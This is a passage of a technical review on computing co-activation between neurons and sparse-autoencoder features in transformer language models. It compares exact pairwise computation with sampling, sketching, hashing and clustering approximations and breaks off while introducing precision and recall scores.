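# Validating approximate co-activation methods against exhaustive computation on small models

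## What is co-activation, and what does an exhaustive computation give?

Co-activation is the tendency of two internal units of a neural network to be active on the same inputs. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work inside, measure it because units that are active together may belong to the same mechanism, and because the measurement requires only running the network on text and recording the activity. A network with a million units has half a trillion pairs, so researchers studying large models approximate by sampling the text, compressing the running totals, or grouping the units before comparing them. They can test an approximation on a model small enough to compute every pair, or on one whose mechanism is already understood, and then ask whether a good result also holds for a frontier model. No published study appears to compare approximate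 estimates with the exact matrix, and the exact matrix with a known mechanism, on transformers of several sizes. The evidence comes from studies that each cover one or two parts of this test.

### Units and circuits

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of neurons and processes one token at a time.

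*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) gives a neuron's activation as σ(w·x + b), which is a weighted sum of the stream x plus a constant b, passed through a fixed nonlinear function σ. This gives one number per token. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the product to the stream. An attention head outputs a vector, so anyone who includes heads in a co-activation study has to choose a single number to represent each one, such as the vector's length.

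Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units for studying structure. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained on the model's activations, that is meant to find better ones. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) explains the underlying assumption that an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, each with its own coefficient. Training penalises both the squared error in the SAE's reconstruction of the vector and the number of nonzero coefficients. The dictionary entries are called features. Li and colleagues studied a dictionary of about 16,000 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2b, a two-billion-parameter Google model. On an average token, 41 of these features are active and the rest are exactly zero.

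A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation. The standard example is induction, in which a few attention heads let a model copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. After a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" once, a second "Harry" makes "Potter" the likely continuation. Researchers establish that a component belongs to a circuit mainly by ablation, which means removing or replacing its output and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. Measuring co-activation involves no intervention, so it takes less computation, but this is also the reason for most of the doubt about it.

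### Measuring co-activation

Pearson correlation uses the raw activations. A unit's deviation on a token is its activation there minus its mean activation over all tokens. The correlation is the sum over all tokens of the product of the two units' deviations, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squared deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

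Other measures first use a threshold to classify each activation as firing or not firing, and studies set that threshold differently. Li and colleagues counted a feature as firing when its coefficient exceeded 1, while Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, required an activation of at least 20 per cent of the feature's maximum. For a pair of units A and B, these measures then use only four counts: the tokens on which both fire, only A fires, only B fires, and neither fires.

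Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both units fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. The phi coefficient is

(both × neither − only A × only B) / √(A fires × A silent × B fires × B silent),

and it equals the Pearson correlation of the two yes-or-no sequences.

Suppose that in 1,000 tokens, A fires on 50, B fires on 40, and both fire on 20. If they were independent, we would expect 50 × 40 / 1,000 = 2 joint firings, so they fire together ten times as often as expected by chance. At least one fires on 70 tokens, so their Jaccard similarity is 20/70, or 0.29. A fires alone on 30 tokens, B fires alone on 20, and neither fires on 930, so phi is (20 × 930 − 30 × 20) / √(50 × 950 × 40 × 960) = 0.42.

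The table below compares this pair with two others and adds three measures that Li and colleagues also used. The Dice score is twice the joint count divided by the sum of the two units' counts. The overlap coefficient is the joint count divided by the count of the rarer unit. Simple matching is the share of tokens on which the two units are both active or both inactive.

| Pair, over 1,000 tokens | A fires | B fires | Both | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap | Simple matching | Phi |
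|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Frequent and independent | 500 | 500 | 250 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| B fires only where A does | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

Jaccard doesn't correct for chance, so two unrelated units that fire often score higher on it than the strongly related pair in the example. Simple matching is nearly useless for units that rarely fire, because the score mostly reflects inputs where neither unit fires. The nested pair, where B never fires without A, has a perfect overlap coefficient but a low Jaccard score. An "exact" matrix is therefore exact only for a stated measure and threshold, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of pairs.

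How much the choice of measure matters depends on the question. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a public text collection, through Gemma-2-2b. They took at most 1,024 tokens from each document and cut them into blocks of 256. They counted two features as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block, so the counts describe passages rather than single tokens. For each of the five yes-or-no measures, they clustered the features and checked how well the clusters matched the features' geometry, meaning how closely the features' directions align in activation space. Phi gave the best match, with agreement 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels, so chance can't explain it. But all five measures found a cluster of features that fire on code and mathematics.

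So the coarse split appears under any reasonable measure, and phi is a sensible default for sparse features when finer detail matters. However, geometry is only another description of the model, and a measure that matches it well may not reflect which features influence which.

### What every pair costs

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all, which form about 680 million distinct pairs. At four bytes per value, the full table takes 2.7 gigabytes and would fit in a laptop's memory.

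The activations behind the table are another matter. Gurnee and colleagues wanted correlations over 100 million tokens of the Pile, and storing the activations of two GPT-2 Medium models over that much text would take about 79 terabytes at four bytes each. They kept running totals instead: the mean and the sum of squares for every neuron, and the sum of products for every pair. The correlation follows from those totals,

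(Σxy − n·x̄·ȳ) / √((Σx² − n·x̄²)(Σy² − n·ȳ²)),

where n is the number of tokens and x̄ and ȳ are the means. Each batch of text goes through the model once, and the program can then discard its activations. Apart from rounding, nothing in this is approximate.

They wanted to find neurons that reappear in separately trained models. They took five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and different random starting weights, and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four. For a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other models. A neuron counted as universal if its average best correlation exceeded the baseline average by more than 0.5. In one GPT-2 Medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, and in a GPT-2 Small model 4.16 per cent did. These correlations are between models, whereas a co-activation method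 tries to estimate the matrix of correlations within one model. Running the same procedure with a model paired against itself would produce that matrix.

Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is much larger. It has 126 layers with an MLP width of 53,248, which gives about 6.7 million neurons, 22.5 trillion pairs and a 90-terabyte table. It has 182 times as many neurons as GPT-2 Small, and its table is 33,000 times as large.

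Every token adds one product to every pair's running total. Over 100 million tokens, a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the computation for GPT-2 Small in about twenty minutes and for the Llama model in about seventeen months, or a little over a day with 400 such processors. The Llama paper reports that training the model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 8,000 times as many as this computation would need. Memory is a bigger obstacle. The running totals would fill the memory of more than 1,100 of the 80-gigabyte processors that Meta trained on. Working through the table one block at a time avoids this, but requires either storing 2.7 petabytes of activations or running the model again for each block. An exhaustive computation at this size is possible, though few groups would think it worth the money for a single table.

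Exhaustive computation has been extended to larger models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) computed the Pearson correlation for all neuron pairs between models from different families, with up to 30 billion parameters and about 2 million neurons. A full table for two models of that size has about 4 trillion entries, but they kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's closest match, so they did not need to hold the whole table at once. Untrained networks yielded few matches and no trend with size, which suggests that the search does not produce spurious matches just because there are more candidates. They used about 10 million tokens, a tenth of the number Gurnee and colleagues had used on much smaller models.

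### Why sparse units are cheaper

A unit that is exactly zero on a token adds nothing to any sum of products, so a program can skip it. With 41 active features on a token, there are 41 × 40 / 2 = 820 pairs to update, out of about 130 million in the dictionary that Li and colleagues used. (The true average is somewhat higher, because tokens with unusually many active features add disproportionately many pairs.) A dictionary of a million features would have 500 billion pairs but still need about 820 updates per token if the number of active features stayed at 41. Ten million tokens would then update at most 8.2 billion different pairs, and the program would not need to reserve space for the rest. The saving applies to Pearson correlation as well as to the yes-or-no measures, because the means and sums of squares are computed per feature and take almost no compute.

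Neurons in GPT-2 don't allow the computation to be reduced this way. Their nonlinear function, GELU, outputs small values for most negative inputs but almost never exactly zero, so every token contributes to all 680 million pairs. One can set a threshold and treat small activations as zero, but that computes a different statistic.

Some recent large models fall in between. They use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits each MLP into many small ones and runs only a few on any token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with 384 selectable experts and one that always runs, and each expert has 3,072 neurons (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Only seven experts per layer run on a given token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, activates 16 of 896 experts.

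| Units | Number | Pairs | Full table at four bytes | Pairs to update per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small neurons | 36,864 | 680 million | 2.7 GB | 680 million |
| Llama 3 405B neurons | 6.7 million | 22.5 trillion | 90 TB | 22.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro neurons | 72 million | 2.6 quadrillion | 10 PB | 0.86 trillion |
| SAE features, one layer of Gemma-2-2b | 16,000 | 130 million | 0.5 GB | about 820 |

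DeepSeek-V4-Pro's co-activation table is more than a hundred times the size of the Llama model's, but each token updates fewer of its entries. The amount of arithmetic grows with how densely neurons activate, while the memory needed grows with the number of units. Sampling, sketching and clustering can reduce one or the other.

The saving for SAE features also depends on counting token by token. Far more than 41 distinct features fire in a 256-token block. If 2,000 did, there would be about two million pairs to count. Coarser counting therefore takes more computation per block. It also changes what "together" means, because a feature that fires on the first line of a passage counts as co-occurring with one that fires on the last.

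Exact counts over SAE features are now routine at moderate size. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) build a matrix X with one row per sentence of a biology textbook and one column per feature, recording whether each feature fired in each sentence. Multiplying the transpose of X by X gives all the joint counts, with each feature's own count on the diagonal, and the Jaccard similarities can be computed from these counts. They do the same for paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. Before counting, they discard features that track punctuation, formatting or general exposition, so the counts are exact but cover only a chosen subset of the dictionary.

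Balcells and colleagues used SAEs with 24,576 features at each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. They compared every feature with every feature in the next layer, more than 6 billion pairs in total, over 10 million tokens. For each pair they computed Pearson correlation, Jaccard similarity and two one-directional measures. "Sufficiency" is the share of the earlier feature's firings on which the later feature also fires, and "necessity" is the share of the later feature's firings on which the earlier one also fires. The results for all four measures took up about 100 gigabytes.

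### Three kinds of ground truth

When researchers test an approximate co-activation method against the ground truth, "ground truth" can mean the exact matrix on a fixed set of inputs, the value that matrix would take over all inputs of interest, or the mechanism in the model. The study by Balcells and colleagues is relevant to all three.

The exact matrix is the easiest to obtain. Once the inputs, units, measure and threshold are fixed, every entry has one correct value that doesn't depend on interpretation. The approximation error is the difference between an estimate and that value.

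Even an exact matrix for a sample of text is only an estimate of co-activation over all inputs. The difference between the matrix and the long-run values is the sampling error. Sparse features make counting fast because few pairs fire together, but the low counts also make this error large. Between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Small, Balcells and colleagues found that at least 96 per cent of feature pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens. At 10 million tokens, 86 per cent still did. A count of ten has a random error of about a third even if the tokens are independent, and tokens from the same document are not. To check their results, they recomputed the Pearson matrix on 100 million tokens. Corresponding entries differed by a mean absolute value of 0.00019, and the sets of pairs that never fired together overlapped by 97.7 per cent. They judged the change negligible, which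 is right for the matrix as a whole. But most entries are close to zero in both versions, so an average over billions of them is weak evidence about the few strong pairs among rare features. Using more text from the Pile also cannot correct for the kinds of text that the Pile lacks.

To study the mechanism, Balcells and colleagues used ablation. They set a feature in one layer to zero, left everything else unchanged, including the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and recorded how much a feature in the next layer changed. For each pair of layers, they sampled ten feature pairs from each of ten similarity bands. The average effect rose with similarity under all four measures, but they describe the measures as weak indicators of causal effect, with Jaccard the weakest.

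An estimate can therefore match the exact co-activation matrix and still be wrong about the mechanism. Two features may fire together because both depend on a third, even though neither influences the other. Ablation can also miss real causes. Balcells and colleagues point out that when either of two earlier features is enough to trigger a later one, removing just one of them changes nothing.

Conversely, a connection can exist in the weights without showing up in the activity on a given set of texts. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) ignored activations and computed from the weights how well the output directions of each component line up with the input directions of every later one. Scoring the 630 million candidate connections in GPT-2 Small took 15 seconds on a consumer graphics processor, and scoring the 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B took 11 minutes. The scores are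 exact, but they describe the channels that the weights permit, whether or not any text uses them. Wang still had to intervene to test whether the map was relevant to behaviour. Ablating one group of strongly coupled heads, which contained all five known induction heads, removed 94.7 per cent of the model's ability to copy from its context.

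## How do sampling, sketching and clustering avoid comparing every pair?

Computing the exact pair scores block by block saves memory without approximation. Dravid and colleagues kept a running list of each neuron's strongest partners and updated it after each block. Wang scored GPT-2 Small's neuron pairs in 66 tiles of 38 megabytes each, saving the high scores and a histogram of the rest. But both procedures still compare every pair, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of units.

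Rounding errors can distort any such computation, because the correlation formula subtracts large totals that can be nearly equal. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) uses 64-bit numbers for its running totals. It also includes a quick check of the code by correlating a set of activations with itself, which gives 1 to six decimal places.

Sampling, sketching, hashing and grouping go further and accept some error in exchange for less arithmetic, less memory or both.

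### Sampling: every pair, fewer tokens

The simplest shortcut is to compute every pair on less text. Using one per cent of the tokens takes one per cent of the arithmetic, although the table of pairs stays the same size. For two unrelated units and T independent tokens, the measured correlation has a standard error of about 1/√T, which is 0.01 for 10,000 tokens and 0.001 for a million.

A standard error of 0.01 is harmless for a single correlation, but GPT-2 Small has 680 million neuron pairs. If all of them were unrelated, the most extreme would still be about six standard errors from zero, which on 10,000 tokens is a correlation of about 0.06. A sample of 10,000 tokens therefore does little harm to a search for correlations above 0.3, but a search for correlations around 0.05 would return many pairs that correlate only by chance.

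Tokens from one document count for less than the formula assumes. If a passage is about cooking, the features for food and recipes are active throughout it, and its hundredth token adds little to what the first ten showed. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, cite several studies which found that language-model representations change smoothly over time. With m tokens from each document, the effective number of tokens is roughly

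T / (1 + (m − 1)c),

where c is the correlation between what two tokens of the same document contribute to the estimate. Even a small c matters. With 1,024 tokens per document and c = 0.01, a million tokens are worth about 89,000 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.0034 instead of 0.001. Taking ten tokens from each of 100,000 documents would avoid nearly all of this loss. The model still has to read the text before each chosen token, but the program can skip the pairwise arithmetic for the rest.

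The 1/√T rule is also misleading for features that rarely fire. If two features each fire on ten tokens in a million and coincide once, their phi coefficient is 0.1, which is a hundred standard errors from zero under that rule. Only one unrelated pair in 10,000 would coincide by chance, but among 130 million such pairs, about 13,000 would. Sampling can also miss a real pair. If two features fire together once every 100,000 tokens, a sample of 10,000 tokens has a 90 per cent chance of containing no joint firing.

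*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) works in this range. It scored all pairs of SAE features on samples of 5,000 texts to find surprising correlations, such as one between offensive language and mentions of religion. Its score, normalised pointwise mutual information, compares how often two features fire together with how often they would by chance. The score reaches its maximum of 1 whenever two features fire on exactly the same texts, even if there is only one such text. A ranking by this score therefore needs a minimum count or a separate check of each discovery. The study checked what fraction of its discovered pairs were truly correlated.

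### Sketching: fewer cells than pairs

A count sketch saves memory by letting many pairs share a cell. *Active Sampling Count Sketch (ASCS) for Online Sparse Estimation* (Dai, Desai and colleagues, 2021) uses it for covariance tables with trillions of entries. The covariance of two units is the average, over tokens, of the product of their deviations from their means. This equals their correlation if each unit is first scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Every entry is therefore a running total, and the sketch keeps these totals in K small tables, each with R cells (usually called buckets).

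1. In each table, one hash function assigns every pair to a bucket, in effect at random, and another gives the pair a sign, +1 or −1.
2. For each token, the program computes a pair's product, divides it by T, multiplies it by the pair's sign and adds it to the pair's bucket in every table.
3. To estimate a pair, the program reads its bucket in each table, multiplies each reading by the pair's sign, and takes the median of the K answers.

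In a toy example with three tables, pair AB has a true correlation of 0.80 and collides with one other pair in each table.

| Table | AB's sign | Other pair in the bucket | Bucket total | Estimate for AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | GH, correlation 0.70, sign − | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | − | CD, correlation 0.05, sign + | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | + | EF, correlation −0.10, sign − | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The median is 0.75, close to the true value, while the mean would be 0.58. The collision with GH makes one estimate badly wrong, which lowers the mean but has little effect on the median. With a second such collision, the method would have missed the pair. Collisions can also create false discoveries. Going by table 2 alone, the nearly unrelated pair CD would appear to have a correlation of −0.75. Random signs help because a real bucket holds many pairs, and the signs make their small contributions tend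 to cancel instead of adding up.

They don't cancel completely. For a single table, the analysis by Dai and colleagues multiplies the ordinary standard error by a noise factor of

√(1 + (p − 1)(1 − α)/(R − α)),

where p is the number of pairs, α is the share of pairs that are truly correlated, and R is the number of buckets. The fraction is roughly the number of unrelated pairs per bucket. With twenty per bucket the factor is 4.6, so a million independent tokens give an error of 0.0046 instead of 0.001. For GPT-2 Small and ten million buckets, it is 8.3.

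With K tables, the fraction is multiplied by π/(2K). For a fixed amount of memory, the noise from unrelated pairs is up to a quarter worse than in one large table. The extra tables are still useful because they protect against collisions like the one between AB and GH. If 0.5 per cent of pairs are strong and each bucket holds twenty pairs, a strong pair has about a 10 per cent chance of sharing a bucket with another strong pair in any one table.

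The formula assumes that every pair outside the share α has a covariance of exactly zero, which is probably too optimistic for neurons. A count sketch suits a table in which nearly every entry really is zero, but if the 68 pairs in a GPT-2 Small bucket have true correlations of around 0.02 in either direction, their signed total is typically about 0.16, and more text does not reduce it.

The sketch also saves no arithmetic on dense activations, because the program still computes every pair's product and then adds it to K tables instead of one. On sparse activations it can skip the zeros, as exact counting does, if the units' means are small compared with their standard deviations. SAE features meet this condition. A feature that fires with constant strength on one token in 400 has a mean of about 5 per cent of its standard deviation, and ignoring the means of two such features changes their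 correlation by only 0.0025. The buckets store totals without recording which pairs contributed to them, so to find the strong pairs the program has to query every pair at the end or maintain a list of leading candidates as it goes.

### Dropping weak pairs along the way

Most of the noise in a bucket comes from pairs that nobody is looking for. Active Sampling Count Sketch (ASCS), the method that Dai and colleagues propose, stops adding them. For an exploration period of T₀ tokens it works like an ordinary count sketch. After that, the program looks up a pair's current estimate before each addition and adds the new product only if the estimate has reached a threshold, which rises in a straight line:

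τ(t) = τ(T₀) + θ(t − T₀)/T.

The threshold has to rise because the estimates grow as more tokens are processed. Step 2 divides each product by the final number of tokens, T, so a pair with covariance u has a total of only about ut/T after t tokens. If θ is smaller than u, a strong pair's total stays above the threshold. The totals of unrelated pairs stay near zero, so they fall below the threshold and those pairs stop adding noise. On a very large genetics dataset, ASCS needed about a tenth of the plain sketch's memory for comparable results.

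The exploration period should be short, so that the filtering starts early, but long enough for strong pairs to stand out. For one table, the probability that a pair with covariance u fails the first test is at most

p₀ · Φ(−(√T₀ · u − T · τ(T₀)/√T₀) / (κσ)) + (1 − p₀).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, κ is the noise factor above, σ is the standard deviation of a single product, and p₀ is the probability that the pair shares its bucket with no other strong pair. If there are a million tokens in total, twenty pairs per bucket, one strong pair in a thousand and a starting threshold of 0.0001, about 33,000 tokens of exploration are enough to keep the risk of losing a pair with a correlation of 0.05 below 5 per cent. The user then chooses the largest θ that keeps the risk of losing the pair later within a second limit, which Dai and colleagues set at 15 per cent.

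These guarantees depend on assumptions that language-model activations can easily violate, such as tokens arriving in random order. If tokens arrive document by document, the exploration period covers a few dozen documents, and a pair that matters only in legal texts may never appear in it. Shuffling the tokens fixes this but requires buffering activations.

The bound also assumes that each pair's running average is normally distributed, which fails for rare features. A pair that fires together on average once in 100,000 tokens has a 72 per cent chance of never firing together in the first 33,000. Its estimate then contains only collision noise, and if that falls below the threshold, the program ignores the pair's later joint firings. The published algorithm also keeps only estimates above a positive threshold, so finding units that exclude each other would require comparing absolute values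 instead.

### Sketching without forming the pairs

ASCS still processes every pair on every token. Rasmus Pagh's *Compressed Matrix Multiplication* (2011) can avoid this because the exact table is the activation matrix multiplied by its own transpose, which is how *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) defines co-activation.

*Compressed Matrix Multiplication* (2011) builds a count sketch of a matrix product without computing the product's entries. Each unit gets two hash values, and the bucket for the pair (a, b) is the first hash of a plus the second hash of b, modulo R, the number of buckets. For each token, the program hashes the activations into two short lists, one for each hash, and multiplies the lists as if they were polynomials. Multiplying polynomials adds their exponents, which here are the hash values, so every pair's product is added to the correct bucket. The fast Fourier transform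 does the multiplication in about R log R steps.

With a million buckets, that is about 20 million steps per token for GPT-2 Small, compared with 680 million for the exact table. But each bucket would hold 680 pairs, which gives a noise factor of 26. Background correlations of 0.02 would then add an error of about 0.5, enough to hide nearly all the real correlations. *Engineering Compressed Matrix Multiplication with the Fast Walsh-Hadamard Transform* (2026) found speedups of up to 40 times over Intel's standard routine on 64-core machines when a few large entries dominated the product. SAE features come closest to that pattern, but counting their pairs directly takes even less computation, at about 820 updates per token. The method would best suit units that are often active but have few strong correlations, and it isn't clear that neurons qualify.

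Dasarathy, Shah and colleagues (2013), in *Sketching Sparse Matrices*, compress the units instead of the pairs. They add the units together in random pools, with each unit in a few pools, and record only the covariances between pools. If each of N units has at most d strong partners and every other covariance is zero, on the order of √(dN) · log N pools are enough to recover the whole table exactly, with high probability. For GPT-2 Small with ten partners per neuron, that is about 6,400 pools and 20 million pairs of pools, ignoring constant factors.

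The recovery stage still involves every pair. It looks for the table with the smallest sum of absolute values among those consistent with the pool covariances, and this search runs over all N² entries. The guarantee also fails when many strong pairs involve the same unit. This is common in co-activation data. Bhalla and colleagues observe that features that fire everywhere co-activate with everything and dominate the raw statistics.

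### Searching for strong partners

A researcher who wants only the strong pairs may not need a table. Take a unit's activations over T tokens, subtract their mean, and divide by the square root of the sum of squared deviations. This gives a vector z of length 1, and the Pearson correlation of units a and b is the inner product of their vectors:

r = Σ z_a(t) · z_b(t), summed over all tokens t.

The squared distance between the two vectors is 2 − 2r, so strongly correlated units are close together. Finding them is a nearest-neighbour problem, for which fast approximate methods exist.

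Hashing with random planes gives each unit a label and compares two units only if their labels match. To make a label, the program draws a random number for each token, takes the inner product of these numbers with the unit's vector, and keeps only the sign. It repeats this with new random numbers until the label has sixteen signs. Each sign matches between two units with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π, which is 50 per cent for unrelated units, 67 per cent at r = 0.5 and 86 per cent at r = 0.9.

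With 50 independent sets of labels, a pair correlated at 0.9 has a 99 per cent chance of matching at least once. An unrelated pair has a 0.08 per cent chance, so GPT-2 Small would yield about half a million false candidates, few enough to check exactly. But a pair correlated at 0.5 has only a 7 per cent chance. Shorter labels would catch more of these pairs and many more unrelated ones.

Random projection keeps the numbers instead of their signs. A count sketch can do this if it hashes tokens rather than pairs. Each unit gets m counters, and each token's activation is given a random sign and added to one of them. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026), which uses the technique for a different purpose, quotes a lemma showing that such sketches approximately preserve inner products. The variance falls as 1/m, so the error in a correlation is about 1/√m.

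Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) used sketches in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* to find which features of one SAE reappear in another. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features, so comparing two of the largest exhaustively would mean correlating 17 billion pairs of features over about 89 million texts. Instead, they compressed each feature to a sketch of 512 numbers, used the sketches to propose 32 candidate partners per feature, and then computed the exact correlations of those candidates on the full collection.

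With 512 numbers, the error is about 0.044. Among 131,072 unrelated features, the 32nd-highest estimate would be about 0.15 by chance, so a partner with a true value of 0.3 is almost sure to make the top 32, and one with a true value of 0.15 has an even chance. If a feature has more than 32 close partners, some could still be left out.

Because the second pass is exact, this procedure can miss a match but cannot invent one. Peng and colleagues claim that SAE features are more stable than people had thought, and report that about 70 per cent of the features in SAEs of width 4,096 have matches in every larger SAE. Matches missed in the search could only have lowered that figure, so they don't undermine the claim. The same error could, however, falsely support a claim that two features are unrelated.

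### Grouping before comparing

Clustering avoids comparing every pair if the units are grouped first and then compared only within their groups. The term also covers grouping units by the results after computing all the pairs, as Li and colleagues did with SAE features, but this saves no work.

Dividing GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons into 64 equal blocks of 576 and comparing only neurons in the same block reduces the number of pairs 64-fold. Each block has 165,600 pairs, for a total of 10.6 million. The method skips every pair that crosses two blocks, however strong it is. If the blocks are random, it skips 98 per cent of the strong pairs. Repeating the procedure with 64 different random divisions would take about as many comparisons as checking every pair, and would still miss more than a third of the strong ones.

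The grouping has to use some information about which units belong together, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Grouping by layer takes no extra computation and cuts the number of pairs twelvefold, but it discards every pair between layers, including those that link a component to the later ones it feeds. Grouping by coarse activity, such as a unit's average activation on each type of document, keeps pairs that share a topic but misses those that work together across topics.

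Clustering can reduce the number of comparisons by comparing the groups' averages first, then comparing individual units only in the promising pairs of groups. This works when the units within a group behave alike, but otherwise averaging dilutes the signal. For example, if two groups of 576 neurons each are unrelated except for one pair with a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between the group averages is 0.8/576, or about 0.0014, barely more than the standard error on a million tokens.

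Using smaller random groups works better. Dai and colleagues describe a method by Gregory Valiant that sums random sets of vectors, looks for correlated sums, and searches exhaustively only within the sets that produced them. The method assumes that nearly all the vectors are extremely weakly correlated, so background correlations are a problem for it too.

The table gives approximate costs for GPT-2 Small's neurons, leaving out constant factors.

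| Method | Numbers stored | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Exact table | 680 million | 680 million |
| Sampling 1 per cent of the tokens | 680 million | 6.8 million on average |
| Count sketch, 5 tables of 10 million buckets | 50 million | 3.4 billion |
| Compressed multiplication, 5 tables of 1 million buckets | 5 million | 100 million |
| Random planes, 50 labels of 16 signs | 29 million | 29 million, plus checking the candidates |
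| 64 separate blocks | 10.6 million | 10.6 million |

### Grouping after a full fit: the Ising model

Bhalla and colleagues group SAE features by a statistic that takes more work than correlation. They argue that many concepts, such as colours or days of the week, form curved shapes in activation space, and that an SAE spreads each shape over several features. To find those features, they fit a pairwise Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Each feature i has a state sᵢ, which is +1 if it is active and −1 if not, and the probability of a complete on–off pattern is proportional to

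exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The field hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how features i and j are related once the states of all the other features are known. Switching j on multiplies the odds that i is active by e^(4Jᵢⱼ), so a coupling of 0.5 multiplies them by about 7.4. A coupling of zero means that i and j are independent given the rest.

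Raw co-activation has no such condition. Suppose feature C has a coupling of 0.5 with both A and B, A and B have no coupling with each other, and all fields are zero. A and B still have a correlation of 0.21 because both are correlated with C. A co-activation method that gives 0.21 and an Ising fit that gives zero are both correct, so a validation study has to state which one it uses as the reference.

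The model can only condition on the features it includes. If C is in another layer, or is a topic that no feature represents, A and B will appear directly coupled.

Bhalla and colleagues first reduce each feature's activation to on or off. They then fit the couplings, choosing the strength of the penalty on them with a criterion that balances goodness of fit against complexity. Next, they apply the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with unusually strong internal links, to the absolute values of the couplings. Finally, they check whether each group's activity has the low-dimensional structure that a curved shape would produce.

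The absolute values matter because features that split a concept, such as one for each day of the week, rarely fire together and have strongly negative couplings. Correlation barely reflects this, since two features that each fire on 1 per cent of tokens and never fire together have a correlation of only −0.01.

In a comparison on nine features from three known concepts, the couplings and the conditional firing rate (how often one feature fires when the other does) separated the concepts clearly, but Pearson correlation did not. The conditional firing rate can be calculated directly from the exact counts, without fitting. Nine features are too few to settle whether fitting the couplings is worth the extra computation, but the result gives little reason to think it always is.

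TopK SAEs pose a further difficulty because they keep only the k largest activations on each token. The number of active features is therefore practically fixed, so the state of any one feature can be worked out from the states of all the others. The theorem that links zero couplings to independence requires every on–off pattern to be possible. Bhalla and colleagues used plain TopK in their synthetic tests, but for Llama 3.1 8B they used a variant that fixes the number only on average over a batch, which should reduce the problem. *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score* deals with a related distortion, which arises when researchers fit an Ising model only to cases whose total score reaches a cutoff.

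Fitting an Ising model still involves comparing pairs. Its exact likelihood requires summing over all 2^N on–off patterns of N units, which is intractable in general. Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, replace the likelihood with N separate regressions, each predicting one unit from all the others. With n samples, and n larger than N, the running time grows as n · N³, compared with n · N² for the exact co-activation table.

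Faster solvers exist, but each step of a gradient-based fit on dense data takes about as much arithmetic as computing the exact co-activation matrix, and a fit needs many steps. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, allowed up to 500 steps per regression when applying the method to at most 256 attention heads. The function that Ravikumar and colleagues minimise includes the average product of activations for every pair of units, so their fit requires computing that matrix anyway.

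## How closely do the approximations match an exact pairwise matrix?

Measuring how close an estimated table is to the exact one takes more than one score, because people use the table in different ways. Someone inspecting the hundred strongest pairs needs only those to be right, while someone clustering the units needs many of the weaker pairs to be right too. An estimate can do very well on one score and fail on another, so this section describes the scores before giving the results.

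### Choosing a score

In an example with 1,000 units, there are 499,500 pairs, and 500 of them are strong in the exact matrix. An approximate method ranks all the pairs by its estimates and reports the top k. Precision at k is the share of reported pairs that are strong, and recall at k is the share of the 500 strong pairs that are reported. The two are equal at k = 500. Increasing k never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision.

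Most users want to know whether the reported pairs are real and how many the method missed, which precision and recall measure directly. Their drawback is that they depend on a sharp cutoff. If the 500th strongest pair has a correlation of 0.301 and the 501st has 0.299, swapping them counts as a full error.

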